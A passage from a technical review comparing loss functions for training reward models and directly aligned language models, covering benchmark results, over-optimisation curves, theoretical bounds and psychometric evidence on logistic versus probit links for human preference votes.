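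Xie and colleagues trace some of the differences to something outside the loss shape. Write h for the vector that the reward model's final layer converts into a score. For that layer, the size of an update is

(1 − σ(z)) × ‖h_w − h_l‖.

The first factor is the logistic gradient weight. The second is the distance between the two responses' vectors, which varies widely between pairs with the same z. It is large when one response refuses a request and the other complies, and small when two programs differ by one wrong line. At the same z, pairs that need finer judgement therefore get smaller updates.

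NormBT divides each pair's loss by the ratio of this distance to its running average. Across two base models and two datasets, it raised the RewardBench average by 1 to 2 points and Reasoning accuracy by 3 to 8 points. These gains match or exceed most of the differences between loss shapes in the Skywork-Reward comparison, although NormBT still uses the logistic penalty on z.

### Regression on ratings

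Developers can also train a reward model without pairs, by having annotators rate each response and minimising (r(y) − rating)². Comparing this with pairwise training requires both ratings and preferences for the same responses, which the HelpSteer2 dataset provides. Its annotators rated each response on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which of two responses they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

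In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used these annotations to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Here m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Logistic, −log σ(z) | 91.5 |
| Logistic with margin, −log σ(z − m) | 91.5 |
| Scaled logistic, −m log σ(z) | 92.7 |
| Regression, then logistic | 92.7 |
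| Regression, then scaled logistic | 93.7 |

The scaled loss amounts to counting a strong preference two or three times. The best pairwise loss and the best regression differ by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between them matters little if the loss uses the strength of each preference. The plain logistic loss, which does not use preference strength, scores 1.5 points below regression.

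Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues found a far larger gap in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). They trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on the same two sets of annotations. Regression did better than the logistic loss for 37 of the 40, with a mean RewardBench score of 75.6 against 62.6.

The loss seems unlikely to account for most of these 13 points. The pairwise models trained for one epoch on 6,766 pairs in batches of 64, or about 106 updates. The regression models trained for two epochs on about 20,000 rated responses, or roughly 600 updates. Many pairwise models had barely learned the task. Falcon3-10B scored 57.7, where guessing gives 50. Llama-3.2-3B scored 56.9, but it reached about 75 and 80 when Xie and colleagues trained it with the same loss on two sets of 80,000 pairs.

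The two sets of annotations also differ in content. Wang and colleagues had removed the 22% of pairs on which the annotators' average preference rounded to zero, and another 10% on which annotators disagreed widely. This makes the remaining votes more reliable, but it also removes responses that the regression models could still learn from. A tied pair can contain two excellent answers or two useless ones, and only the ratings show which. A logistic loss can handle ties by counting half a vote in each direction, although Ahrabian and colleagues say that a Bradley-Terry model can't handle them.

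Regression had one more advantage, because its scores also used some of the preference data. Its models predicted five qualities, and Ahrabian and colleagues combined them using the weights that ordered the most validation pairs correctly.

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks for stronger base models, which would reconcile their result with the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Their results give this little support. The largest model, Falcon3-10B, had the largest gap, at 28 points, and Gemma-2-9B, which they cite as an example of a small gap, had a gap of 16 points.

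### Pairing without changing the loss

Regression and logistic training differ in the annotations, the penalty and whether the loss compares responses. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied only the last. Both of their methods use the same ratings and a squared penalty, but one fits each rating and the other fits the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt.

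For a full set of pairs, the second method is equivalent to fitting each rating with a separate constant for each prompt. This follows from the standard identity that the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. The constants help when raters are stricter on some prompts for reasons the model can't learn. But they also discard information, because the model no longer learns how a response compares with responses to other prompts.

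Which effect is larger depends on the data. Lee and colleagues trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its answers to 800 prompts, using ratings from three existing reward models. They measured how far each scorer's chosen answer fell short of the best available one. With 64 or more rated answers per prompt, fitting differences did better for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced the shortfall by 10% to 24%. With few answers per prompt, it had no consistent advantage. HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt, so it falls in the range where absolute ratings can help most.

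Pairwise training did better in *MASPRM* (2025), which trains reward models to judge the intermediate steps of groups of cooperating language models. With training data from the same search runs, a logistic loss on pairs led to a higher percentage of correct final answers than squared regression on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 9.6 percentage points.

### Training on votes and ratings together

Zhang and colleagues trained a shared network with two scoring layers on the sum of a logistic loss on votes and a squared loss on ratings. With the small Gemma model and 40,000 votes, the pairwise layer scored 71.0 on RewardBench, against 64.2 for a model trained on votes alone. The rating layer scored 65.4, against 55.8 for a model trained on ratings alone. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rating layer's score rose from 66.0 to 79.9.

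The joint model saw both datasets and each baseline saw only one, so these gains don't show that the two loss shapes complement each other. In a more informative experiment, they kept only the rated responses that also appeared among the preference pairs, so that the joint model got additional ratings but no additional texts. It still did better than a model trained on votes alone and than averaging the scores of two separately trained models. But the ratings contain information that the votes lack, so the benefit may come from that information and not from the squared penalty. The scaled logistic loss on the same texts would have been a useful comparison.

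### What accuracy leaves out

RewardBench checks only the order of two scores. Cubing every score, or multiplying all the scores on coding prompts by ten, would change a policy trained under a KL penalty but wouldn't change any result in this section's tables. On RewardBench's responses, the best pairwise model of Wang and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, whereas their regression models typically stay between 0 and 4. The two kinds of model have similar accuracy but would affect a policy very differently at the same β.

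The benchmark's pairs also have clear answers. Ahrabian and colleagues took 50 of the pairs that their best models most often got wrong and asked three annotators about each. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 98% of them. Pairs this clear can't show whether a model treats a 60% majority differently from a 99% one, which is the distinction on which the logistic, squared and hinge losses differ most.

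Choosing the best of many responses is a harder test, but it too depends only on how the reward model ranks them. Xie and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 402 responses per prompt, then scored the choices with a larger "gold" reward model as a substitute for human judgement. NormBT's choices scored higher than those of every other logistic variant.

Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores, not just their order. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against their reward models and scored the results with a gold model. With a reward model trained only on votes from the same source as the prompts, the gold score rose slowly and then fell, while the reward model's own score kept rising. With the joint model, the gold score rose throughout, even when they used only its pairwise layer. Better spacing of the scores could explain this, but so could better ordering of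 the unusual responses that a policy produces during training.

*SoliReward* (2025), which compares reward models for generated video, also tests how the loss affects the trained policy. It compares a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties with a loss that uses ties only between two good videos. The Bradley-Terry model had lower accuracy, and the policy trained on it produced less realistic human figures. But that model was also trained on 150,000 additional pairs of bad videos, labelled as ties because both had failed, though one could be much worse than the other. As in the joint training, the loss and the information in the labels changed together, so the effect of the loss shape alone on a policy trained by reinforcement learning remains unmeasured.

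## Experiments with directly trained language models

In a direct alignment method, the shape of the loss affects both how the language model orders responses and how far it moves from the reference policy. The result of a run therefore depends heavily on β and the length of training, and researchers who handle these settings differently have reached different conclusions about the same losses. Three of the four comparisons below use the task of summarising Reddit posts, and the fourth uses school mathematics.

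### Six loss shapes on summaries

In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared their six loss shapes on small models from T5, an older family of Google language models. They first trained a judge with 11 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries. The judge relabeled every training pair and later compared the trained models' summaries with those of a strong fixed opponent. Because the same judge produced the labels and the final comparisons, disagreement between annotators and the judge can't explain a falling win rate in this test.

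The experiments covered values of β from 0.01 to 100 and two learning rates for each loss. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with a test every 2,000. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation, because the model's answers get worse while training continues to improve its objective. The peak win rate was about the same for all six losses, and it occurred at about the same KL divergence.

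Performance peaked at a β of about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. These values are rough. Tang and colleagues estimated the peak for each β from the 90th percentile of its test results, and elsewhere they describe a β of about 1 as best for the logistic loss too.

The Taylor expansion near z = 0 explains only part of this difference. It predicts that the logistic loss needs twice the β of the squared loss and that the exponential loss needs the same β as the squared loss, but in the experiment the exponential loss regularised about as weakly as the logistic loss. The expansion probably fails because z doesn't stay small when β is large. At β = 10, a log-ratio difference of 0.1 already gives z = 1, where the squared and truncated quadratic losses stop widening the gap while the exponential and logistic losses keep widening it.

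The measured KL divergences fit this explanation. At large β, they were lowest for the squared and truncated quadratic losses, higher for the hinge, and highest for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. At small β, they hardly differed among the six losses. With β = 0.01, a log-ratio difference of 30 gives a z of 0.3, so every loss still pushes the two scores apart with close to its initial weight.

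Tang and colleagues also trained on the original human votes and had another language model, PaLM 2, compare the resulting models with the supervised starting model. Every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and peak performance was again similar across losses. In direct comparisons at β = 0.1, the losses were roughly even. Changing the labels and the judge therefore moved the best β about as much as changing the loss had.

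### Over-optimisation on human votes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) examined the decline more closely. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human votes on summaries, using DPO, IPO and the hinge version of SLiC. They trained each combination of model size and loss with seven values of β, for one pass over the data each time. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

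All three losses produced the same rise and fall. When β was small, most runs did best after a quarter of the pass, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO and SLiC, which behaved alike, and it showed little or no over-optimisation with the largest model. The same pattern appeared in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with DPO and SLiC on the HH dialogues, so it isn't specific to summaries.

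IPO also reached a lower KL divergence than the other two at the same β, as expected from its gradient weight. Its models may have been stable only because they stayed closer to the reference model, in which case a larger β might have stabilized the DPO models as well.

To describe the curves, Rafailov and colleagues used a formula that earlier work had fitted to reinforcement learning with a reward model:

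win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), with d = √KL.

The constants a and b are estimated from the results. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and moving further from the reference policy beyond that point lowers the win rate. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a peak but don't establish the curve's exact shape around it.

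They also found that, for DPO and SLiC, the share of preference pairs a model ordered correctly had little or no relation to its win rate. For IPO the relation was weak, and it appeared only because larger models did better on both measures. A loss that trains models to order more pairs correctly therefore may not produce models that write better summaries.

The other measurement concerns the falling probability of preferred responses. Each model had been fine-tuned on the preferred summaries before preference training, so those summaries resembled samples from the reference policy. If y is such a sample, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals −KL(π_ref, π), which is never positive. Any movement away from the reference policy then lowers the average log-probability of preferred summaries. Win rates first improved as the average log-ratio fell, and got worse only after it had fallen further.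 A moderate fall is therefore normal when training on such data, and is weak evidence of failure by itself.

None of the three losses controls where the lost probability goes. In a toy experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of choices. Under every loss, training moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that weren't in the data. Repeating the DPO run moved it to different sequences, because many policies fit a single preference equally well.

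### Why a flat loss gives a weaker guarantee

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the squared loss, based on curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes. If a loss curves strongly around its minimum, a policy with nearly the lowest possible loss must have nearly the right scores, whereas if the loss is almost flat there, the scores can be far off with only a small increase in the loss.

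The benchmark is a policy π* that gives every pair the score difference that minimizes the expected loss for its vote share. Suppose an error of u in a log-ratio difference raises the expected loss by at least cu²/2, where c measures the curvature of the loss. If a trained policy π has an expected loss at most ε above that of π*, its average squared error is at most 2ε/c.

This controls the error only on responses like those in the dataset. A second constant, C, measures how much larger the error can be on the responses that π* would write. It is large when the dataset contains few responses of that kind. Finally, turning errors in log-probabilities into a KL divergence requires exponentials, which adds a factor that depends on R, the largest log-ratio difference. The result, averaged over prompts, is

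KL(π*, π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½ exp(R) × Cε/c.

The bound gets worse as c shrinks or R grows. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 with respect to z everywhere, while the logistic loss has a curvature of F(z)(1 − F(z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.045 at z = 3 and 0.000045 at z = 10. Large score differences lower c and raise R together, so DPO can lose its guarantee if training separates the pairs too widely.

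However, the bound has a serious limitation as a reason to choose one loss over another, because the benchmark π* depends on the loss. With β = 0.1 and an 80% majority, the log-ratio difference is 13.9 for the logistic benchmark and 6 for the squared benchmark. The bound measures how reliably training approaches each benchmark, but the one that is easier to reach could be the worse policy. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that π* is among the available policies. For the squared loss, this means that votes follow the linear link, which they concede is less realistic than the logistic link.

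The comparison of curvatures also assumes that ε is the same for both losses. On a unanimous pair, the logistic loss becomes tiny as it flattens. At z = 7.3, both the remaining loss and the curvature are about 0.0007. A small c therefore needn't make ε/c large, and the factor exp(R) may be the greater problem.

### A collapse after 2,000 steps

Agarwal and colleagues tested the prediction on a T5 model with 770 million parameters. They trained it on human votes between pairs of Reddit summaries for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs each, and tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At regular intervals, the language model Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model.

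At first, the logistic and squared losses improved the summaries at a similar rate. With the logistic loss, summary quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the gains from the squared loss lasted to the end of training. Both losses lowered the probability of the preferred and rejected summaries, mildly with the squared loss and very steeply with the logistic loss.

The table gives the state at the end of training for the versions that use a reference policy. The curvatures with respect to z are as published. The bound requires the curvature with respect to the log-ratio difference, which is the curvature with respect to z multiplied by β².

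| | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average log-ratio difference | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Curvature with respect to z | 0.00066 | 2.0 |
| Curvature with respect to the log-ratio difference | 0.0000066 | 0.5 |
| exp(R), using the average as R | 6 × 10³¹ | 108 |

The results match the theory in direction but don't test it precisely. With exp(R) near 10³², the bound on the logistic policy is so loose that it allows almost any outcome, including a good one. The figure of 4.7 is also odd, because the squared loss at β = 0.5 has a target of 2 and should pull larger differences down toward it. The figure may be an average of absolute values, or it may come from a run with a smaller β.

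The difference in β can't easily explain the collapse. Agarwal and colleagues saw no significant difference among the three β values for the squared loss, so it apparently remained stable at 0.1. They found 0.1 best for the logistic loss but show no curves for the larger values. At β = 1, a log-ratio difference of 73 would give z = 73, where the logistic weight is practically zero. A larger β would probably have limited the movement, but it might also have lowered the peak.

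Memorisation is a likely cause of the collapse. The run covered 640,000 pairs, about seven passes if the dataset was the same size as the one Rafailov and colleagues used. The peak came after 64,000 pairs, before the end of the first pass. On later passes the model trains again on the same votes, and the logistic loss on a single memorised vote has no finite minimum. A small KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 did not prevent the collapse.

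Some of the drop in win rate could reflect length, because Agarwal and colleagues instructed the judge, Gemini, to prefer "very short and high quality summaries", and other researchers have found that DPO tends to make responses longer. But the log-probabilities come from the trained model and don't depend on the judge, and their steep fall suggests that training did damage the model.

Agarwal and colleagues also removed the reference policy from the score. With the squared loss, this made the summaries slightly but consistently worse. With the logistic loss, the model collapsed with or without the reference policy, and the average log-ratio difference ended at about 73 in both cases. The reference policy in DPO's score didn't prevent the collapse when the loss kept widening these differences.

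### Twenty variants on school mathematics

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants in a single codebase. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using five random seeds for each method. The table shows selected results on the test questions. The p-values compare each method with DPO, and Li treated a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0026, to correct for the 19 comparisons.

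| Method | What it changes | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | odds, no reference policy, supervised term | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | discourages falls in the preferred response's probability | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | squared loss | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| cDPO | label smoothing | 50.7% | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| Hinge | hinge loss | 49.9% | +0.1 | 0.94 |
| DPO | – | 49.8% | – | – |
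| FocalPO | focal loss | 47.0% | −2.7 | 0.17 |
| SimPO | length-averaged score, no reference policy, margin | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No variant did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse. Li concludes that the loss function is the wrong thing to work on, because its effect is about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size.

The evidence doesn't support an estimate this small. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. A variant with the same standard deviation would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the threshold, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points. Li states that five seeds are enough to detect a one-point difference 80% of the time, but that isn't possible with this much variation.

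A bug in the training code makes differences between seeds hard to interpret, because the code presented the data in the same order for every seed. In the 20-variant runs, 12 methods each ended with identical training loss for all five seeds, yet the results table shows accuracy varying across seeds for every method.

After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points. These runs are better evidence that IPO had an advantage in this setting, although three seeds are very few.

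IPO's advantage may come from the choice of β. Li set β to 0.1 for both methods and wrote IPO's loss as (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the log-ratio difference, which gives h a target of 5. By the Taylor expansion, DPO's loss at β = 0.1 initially behaves like a squared loss with a target of 20. IPO therefore began with four times DPO's regularisation strength, and DPO with a larger β might have performed as well.

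ORPO's supervised term could explain its lead more simply than its odds ratio does. Supervised training on correct solutions, without preference pairs, reached 54.4%, slightly above ORPO's 53.9%. At the usual settings, most of ORPO's gradient comes from its supervised term. DPOP, which came second, also acts directly on the preferred response's probability. On mathematics problems, making a good solution more likely may help more than widening its margin over another solution.

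SimPO's poor result is weak evidence about its design, because Li used β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. With these settings, z reaches the margin only when the preferred solution's average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the other's, a far larger gap than normal text allows. Meng and colleagues had used β values of 2 and above. At 0.1, the loss is almost a straight line over the relevant range, so the gradient keeps nearly its full weight as the gap widens, and SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model moves.

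### Different rankings at seven billion parameters

With a seven-billion-parameter model, SimPO moved from last place to first. Li trained these larger models with low-rank adapters and tested them under two rules. The strict rule accepts an answer only in the required format, while the flexible rule is more lenient about where the answer appears.

| Method | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
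| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| Supervised training | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| Before training | 75.8% | – |

SimPO ranks first only under the strict rule. Under the flexible rule, DPO ranks first and SimPO falls behind IPO, so formatting accounts for much of the change in ranking. DPO beats IPO by about two points under both rules, the opposite of their order at 1.5 billion parameters. But each of these figures effectively represents one run, because the larger models predate the fix for the seed bug. The test has 1,319 questions, and that sample size alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about one point.

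Differences between methods on the training task also did not carry over to other tasks. Li tested five of the methods on harder competition problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, their scores ranged over 19 points on GSM8K but only half a point on the competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning and common sense, training with any of the methods changed the average score by at most 0.3 points.

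*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benchmark, with 17 algorithms and about 3,500 runs. Li points out that it covers only one model scale, so it can't show whether rankings change as models grow.

### How tuning and training length change the answer

The four comparisons gave the losses very different conditions.

| Study | Source of the votes | Pairs processed per run | β | Results compared |
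|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | a judge model, then humans | 640,000 | 0.01 to 100 | near the best checkpoint |
| Rafailov and colleagues | humans | 92,000 | seven values | several checkpoints |
| Agarwal and colleagues | humans | 640,000 | three values | the whole run |
| Li | the model's own solutions | about 1,200 | 0.1 | the end of the run |

The contrast between Tang et al. and Agarwal et al. is the most informative, because both trained T5 models on summaries for 20,000 steps with batches of 32. Tang et al. found that the losses reached similar peak performance, while Agarwal et al. found that only one of the two losses maintained its peak performance. These findings can both be true, because comparing the best checkpoints misses any later collapse, while comparing models at the end of a long run mostly measures stability.

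The learning rate probably matters as well. Agarwal and colleagues used 10⁻⁴, while Tang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the same number of steps could move the model several times further in the first study. With the logistic loss, a high learning rate moves the model to extremes sooner, whereas the squared loss has a target that limits how far the model moves at any learning rate, as long as training remains stable.

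Li's runs, by contrast, were very short, with about 150 updates of eight prompts each. The log-ratio differences may never have reached the range where the hinge and logistic losses behave differently. At β = 0.1, the hinge has full weight until the difference reaches 10. We would therefore expect the two losses to tie in such a short run, as they did in Li's results, and this tie doesn't contradict the collapse that Agarwal and colleagues observed.

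Li's comparison is also limited because its pairs come from mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Everyone who checks a correct solution against an incorrect one should prefer the correct one, so these pairs, like those in RewardBench, are too clear to show how a loss treats a narrow majority. The human votes on summaries contain disagreement, but all three summarisation studies measured success by having a language model judge the finished text. Those judgements combine the effect of the link with the effects of drift, length and early stopping.

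Careful tuning seems to remove most of the difference in peak performance, since IPO and DPO finished close together when Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best β for each method. The choice between the logistic and squared losses probably matters little to a developer who can run such a search and test checkpoints often. But if β has to be fixed in advance and training runs for several passes, the squared loss looks safer, because training for too long or too short a time does less harm.

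## What records of human judgements say about the link function

Training experiments can't isolate the link's effect, because drift, length and early stopping also affect the finished text. It is more direct to check which curve people's votes follow. But a vote share can reflect three different quantities: how often the same person would repeat a choice, how much better that person finds the chosen response, and what share of other people agree. One can be high while another is low, as in the following invented examples.

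| Pair | One person repeats the choice | Strength of preference | People who agree | z from pooled votes, logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The apology, and the same apology with a typo | 99% | slight | 99% | 4.6 |
| The apology and the blunt reply, among people split over manners | 99% | strong | 50% | 0 |
| Two long explanations of a tax rule | 60% | possibly strong | 60% | 0.41 |

A logistic loss uses one score difference to represent three things: how consistently one person repeats a choice, how widely annotators agree on it, and how strongly they prefer it. Thurstone's theory concerns the first, but a preference dataset mostly records the second, and later training uses the score as if it measured the third. A typo that almost every annotator marks down therefore has a large effect on the policy even if they care little about it, while a choice they feel strongly about has no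 effect if they split evenly.

### Why single votes leave the link open

Suppose a dataset has one vote per pair, no response appears twice, and the model can score every response separately. The logistic and probit links can then both fit the votes almost perfectly, because both give every recorded vote a probability of almost 1 if each winner's score is far enough above the loser's.

Testing a link function requires repeated votes on pairs that share responses. If no two pairs share a response, even a thousand votes on each pair can't distinguish one link from another, because setting the score difference z to F⁻¹(η) reproduces a pair's vote share η under any link F. Comparing three responses with each other gives three vote shares but only two free score differences, so the third share can be inconsistent with the link, as in the triple test described earlier.

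Preference datasets rarely contain such triples, so a test of the link function has to rely on the reward model giving similar responses similar scores. A poor fit can then mean either that the link is wrong or that the model can't represent the right scores.

Richer models of the errors are harder to identify from votes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) ranks chatbots with a model that allows their performances to be correlated, and finds that many different sets of correlations fit the votes equally well. This follows from Thurstone's general law, in which the errors affect a vote only through their difference. If an annotator's good mood raises both impressions equally, the vote doesn't change. Measures of how dissimilar two chatbots are come out the same for all the sets of correlations that fit equally well, so the paper uses them to interpret the results.

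### Tests of Thurstone against Bradley-Terry

Thurstone left the shape of the error distribution open in 1927. In a passage that Yellott quotes, Thurstone suggested trying triangular and other distributions, and thought that showing which one fits best might be the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. In a table in Luce's 1959 book, the logistic and probit predictions for pairs were virtually identical.

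The logistic and probit links can be told apart in principle because they make different predictions for a triple. This means they are not equivalent under the standard definition used by Yellott, who cites Burke and Zinnes's *A paired comparison of pair comparisons* (1965) among others: two theories are equivalent for an experiment if they allow exactly the same results. In practice, according to Bower's *Response Strengths and Choice Probability* (1960), the predictions generally differ by less than one percentage point, so choosing between the links would take thousands of observations on each pair.

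If we stretch the logistic curve to match the probit curve as closely as possible, the two never differ by more than about 0.95 percentage points. Even if we know the scores exactly, we need about 9,000 votes on a pair for which the probit link predicts 72% before the gap between the curves reaches twice the standard error of the observed vote share. For a pair at 97.7%, we need about 1,000.

Lopsided pairs are therefore more informative, but mistakes also matter most there. If people follow the probit link but vote at random 2% of the time, the majority share on the second pair falls from 97.7% to 96.8%, the same share that the stretched logistic curve predicts. A test that doesn't account for random votes would then wrongly favour the logistic link.

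Statisticians outside psychology have also found the logistic and probit curves hard to tell apart. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between Logit and Probit Models*, describes a 1967 method by Chambers and Cox that tests the logistic curve as the null hypothesis against the probit, then reverses the roles. Simulations showed that such tests need relatively large samples, and Giles calls the available tools only modestly effective. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) cites Chambers and Cox and a 1992 article by Hal Stern to support the conclusion that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

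*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) helps explain the similarity. It models a comparison as a contest in which each side scores points at random moments and the first to reach r points wins. With r = 1 the result is the Bradley-Terry model, and as r grows it approaches the Thurstone model. With r = 2 the contest is a best-of-three match. If A beats B and B beats C, each 80% of the time, this model predicts that A beats C 94.7% of the time, compared with 94.1% under the logistic link and 95.4% under the probit link. If we think of points as clues, an annotator who decides on the first clue follows the logistic link, and one who weighs many clues comes close to the probit link. In this example, the predictions for these two annotators differ by little more than one percentage point.

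Bower collected four triple tests, two with rats in a T-shaped maze and two with people choosing car colours. The probit column below is calculated from the same shares.

| Choosers | Known shares | Third share, logistic | Third share, probit | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats: sugar, wheat, casein | 55%, 70% | 74% | 74% | 73.8% |
| Rats: 6, 4 or 2 food pellets | 6 over 2: 99.2%; 4 over 2: 96.0% | 83.5% | 74.5% | 83.3% |
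| People, Estes's survey | 71%, 73% | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| People, Bower's survey | 65%, 55% | 70% | 70% | 71% |

Three of the tests can't distinguish between the link functions. Bower's survey had 170 students, so the observed share has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, while the two predictions differ by a fraction of a point.

The pellet experiment supports the logistic link less strongly than the probit prediction's nine-point error suggests, because both predictions depend heavily on the eight choices in a thousand in which rats took two pellets over six. If the true rate were three in a thousand, the probit link would predict 84% and the logistic link 93%, and the probit would look better. Bower also used a separate group of rats for each pair, so differences between groups could affect the result.

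Bower preferred the logistic rule partly because it follows from a simple account of hesitation. A rat looks at one arm of the maze, then either enters it or returns to the centre and looks again. Let p₁ be the chance that it enters the first arm when looking at it, and p₂ the same for the second. If the rat is equally likely to look either way each time, it ends in the first arm with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The model also predicted how often two groups of 15 rats looked from one side to the other before choosing. This prediction is better evidence than another close fit to vote shares, because it tests the process behind the choice.

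Bower suggested another solution, which is to find a measure of strength that doesn't come from the choices. We could then plot vote shares against strength and read off the curve. For language models, the obvious candidates are reward scores and stated strengths of preference.

### Whether reward differences predict agreement

A reward model trained with the logistic loss assigns a probability to every vote, so we can check its calibration. We take pairs that the model hasn't seen, group them by score difference, and find the share of pairs in each group where the annotator chose the higher-scoring response. These shares should follow the logistic curve.

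Good calibration is weak evidence for the logistic link. Suppose people follow the probit link and one response is 2 units better than another, so that it wins 97.7% of the votes. The logistic loss then drives the score difference z towards 3.76, where the logistic curve also gives 97.7%. With one pair per prompt, a flexible reward model can stretch its scores this way for every pair and be perfectly calibrated even though the link is wrong. The error would appear only in comparisons among three or more responses to the same prompt.

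Poor calibration can also have causes other than the link function. A model that has memorised its training votes will be overconfident on new pairs under any link. Random slips by the people judging produce a similar pattern at large score differences. Averages within a group can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the model gives its preferred item a 73% chance of being chosen in two equally common kinds of pair. If people choose that item 100% of the time in one kind and 46% in the other, the group as a whole is calibrated.

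Researchers also use "calibrated" in a second sense. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticises Bradley-Terry rewards as uncalibrated because the scores are only relative. A reward model can therefore predict agreement accurately without indicating whether either response is acceptable.

Accuracy on human votes can't replace a calibration test. The same paper reports that the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was right on 93.8% of RewardBench and 56.6% of PPE-P, a benchmark of people's votes on chatbot answers. The best result it lists on PPE-P is 68.3%. Without repeated votes on the same pairs, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is avoidable. If people split 65 to 35 on every pair, even a model that predicts every vote share exactly would be right only 65% of the time.

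### Stated strength

In some datasets, annotators rate how much better the preferred response is. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes models for scales with up to seven grades, from a strong preference for one option through no preference to a strong preference for the other. Special cases of these models reduce to Bradley-Terry when the scale has only two grades.

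A simple model for such data keeps Thurstone's noisy impressions and adds cut-off points. The perceived difference is z plus logistic noise, and the annotator reports "slightly better" if it falls between 0 and 1 and "much better" if it is above 1. The probability of "slightly better" is then F(1 − z) − F(−z), where F is the logistic function. This probability peaks at only 24%, when z = 0.5, so a pair on which everyone reports a slight preference, such as the apology with and without a typo, contradicts the model. Moving the cut-off from 1 to 4 raises the maximum to 76%, which is still short of unanimity. Graded votes can therefore reveal a difference between how strong a preference is and how widely annotators agree on it, which plain votes can't.

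Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, describe a more general family, the generalised Bradley-Terry models. The annotator reports a number c, positive if the first response is better and larger if it is much better. The probability of each report is proportional to

f(c) × exp(cz),

where f is the distribution of reports when the two responses have equal scores. Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss, which is Φ_f(z) − cz plus a constant. Here Φ_f(z) is the logarithm of the average of exp(cz) under f.

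The choice of f determines the loss. If c can only be 1 or −1, the loss is logistic, apart from a factor of two in the scale. If f is a standard normal distribution, the loss is ½(z − c)² plus a term that doesn't depend on z. No link function gives this squared loss for plain votes, but it is the negative log-likelihood when annotators report strengths with normal noise. IPO's loss has this form with every c set to 1, as if every annotator had reported a strength of exactly 1.

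We can also ask which link these models imply if we keep only the direction of each report. With normal noise, c is normally distributed around z, so it is positive with probability Φ(z), and the directions follow the probit link. If f is uniform between −1 and 1, the probability of a positive report is

(exp(z) − 1)/(exp(z) − exp(−z)) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)),

which is the logistic link. A developer with graded votes could compare the two models on the full distribution of reports, which has much more detail than the share of wins.

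Fitting any of these models still doesn't separate how strong people's preferences are from how much people agree, because the best z for a pair depends only on the average report. Under the uniform model, an average of 0.5 gives a z of 1.8, whether everyone reports 0.5 or three quarters report 1 and the rest report −1. The model predicts a particular spread of reports around that average, so repeated graded votes could show that it is wrong, but the fitted z would be the same in both cases.

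In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, multiplying the loss by the stated strength of preference improved accuracy on RewardBench, while adding a margin didn't. Multiplying treats a stronger preference as more votes for the same response. If one annotator finds the first response much better and another finds the second slightly better, the votes count as three against one, and the logistic loss is lowest when the difference in reward, z, is log 3, or about 1.1.

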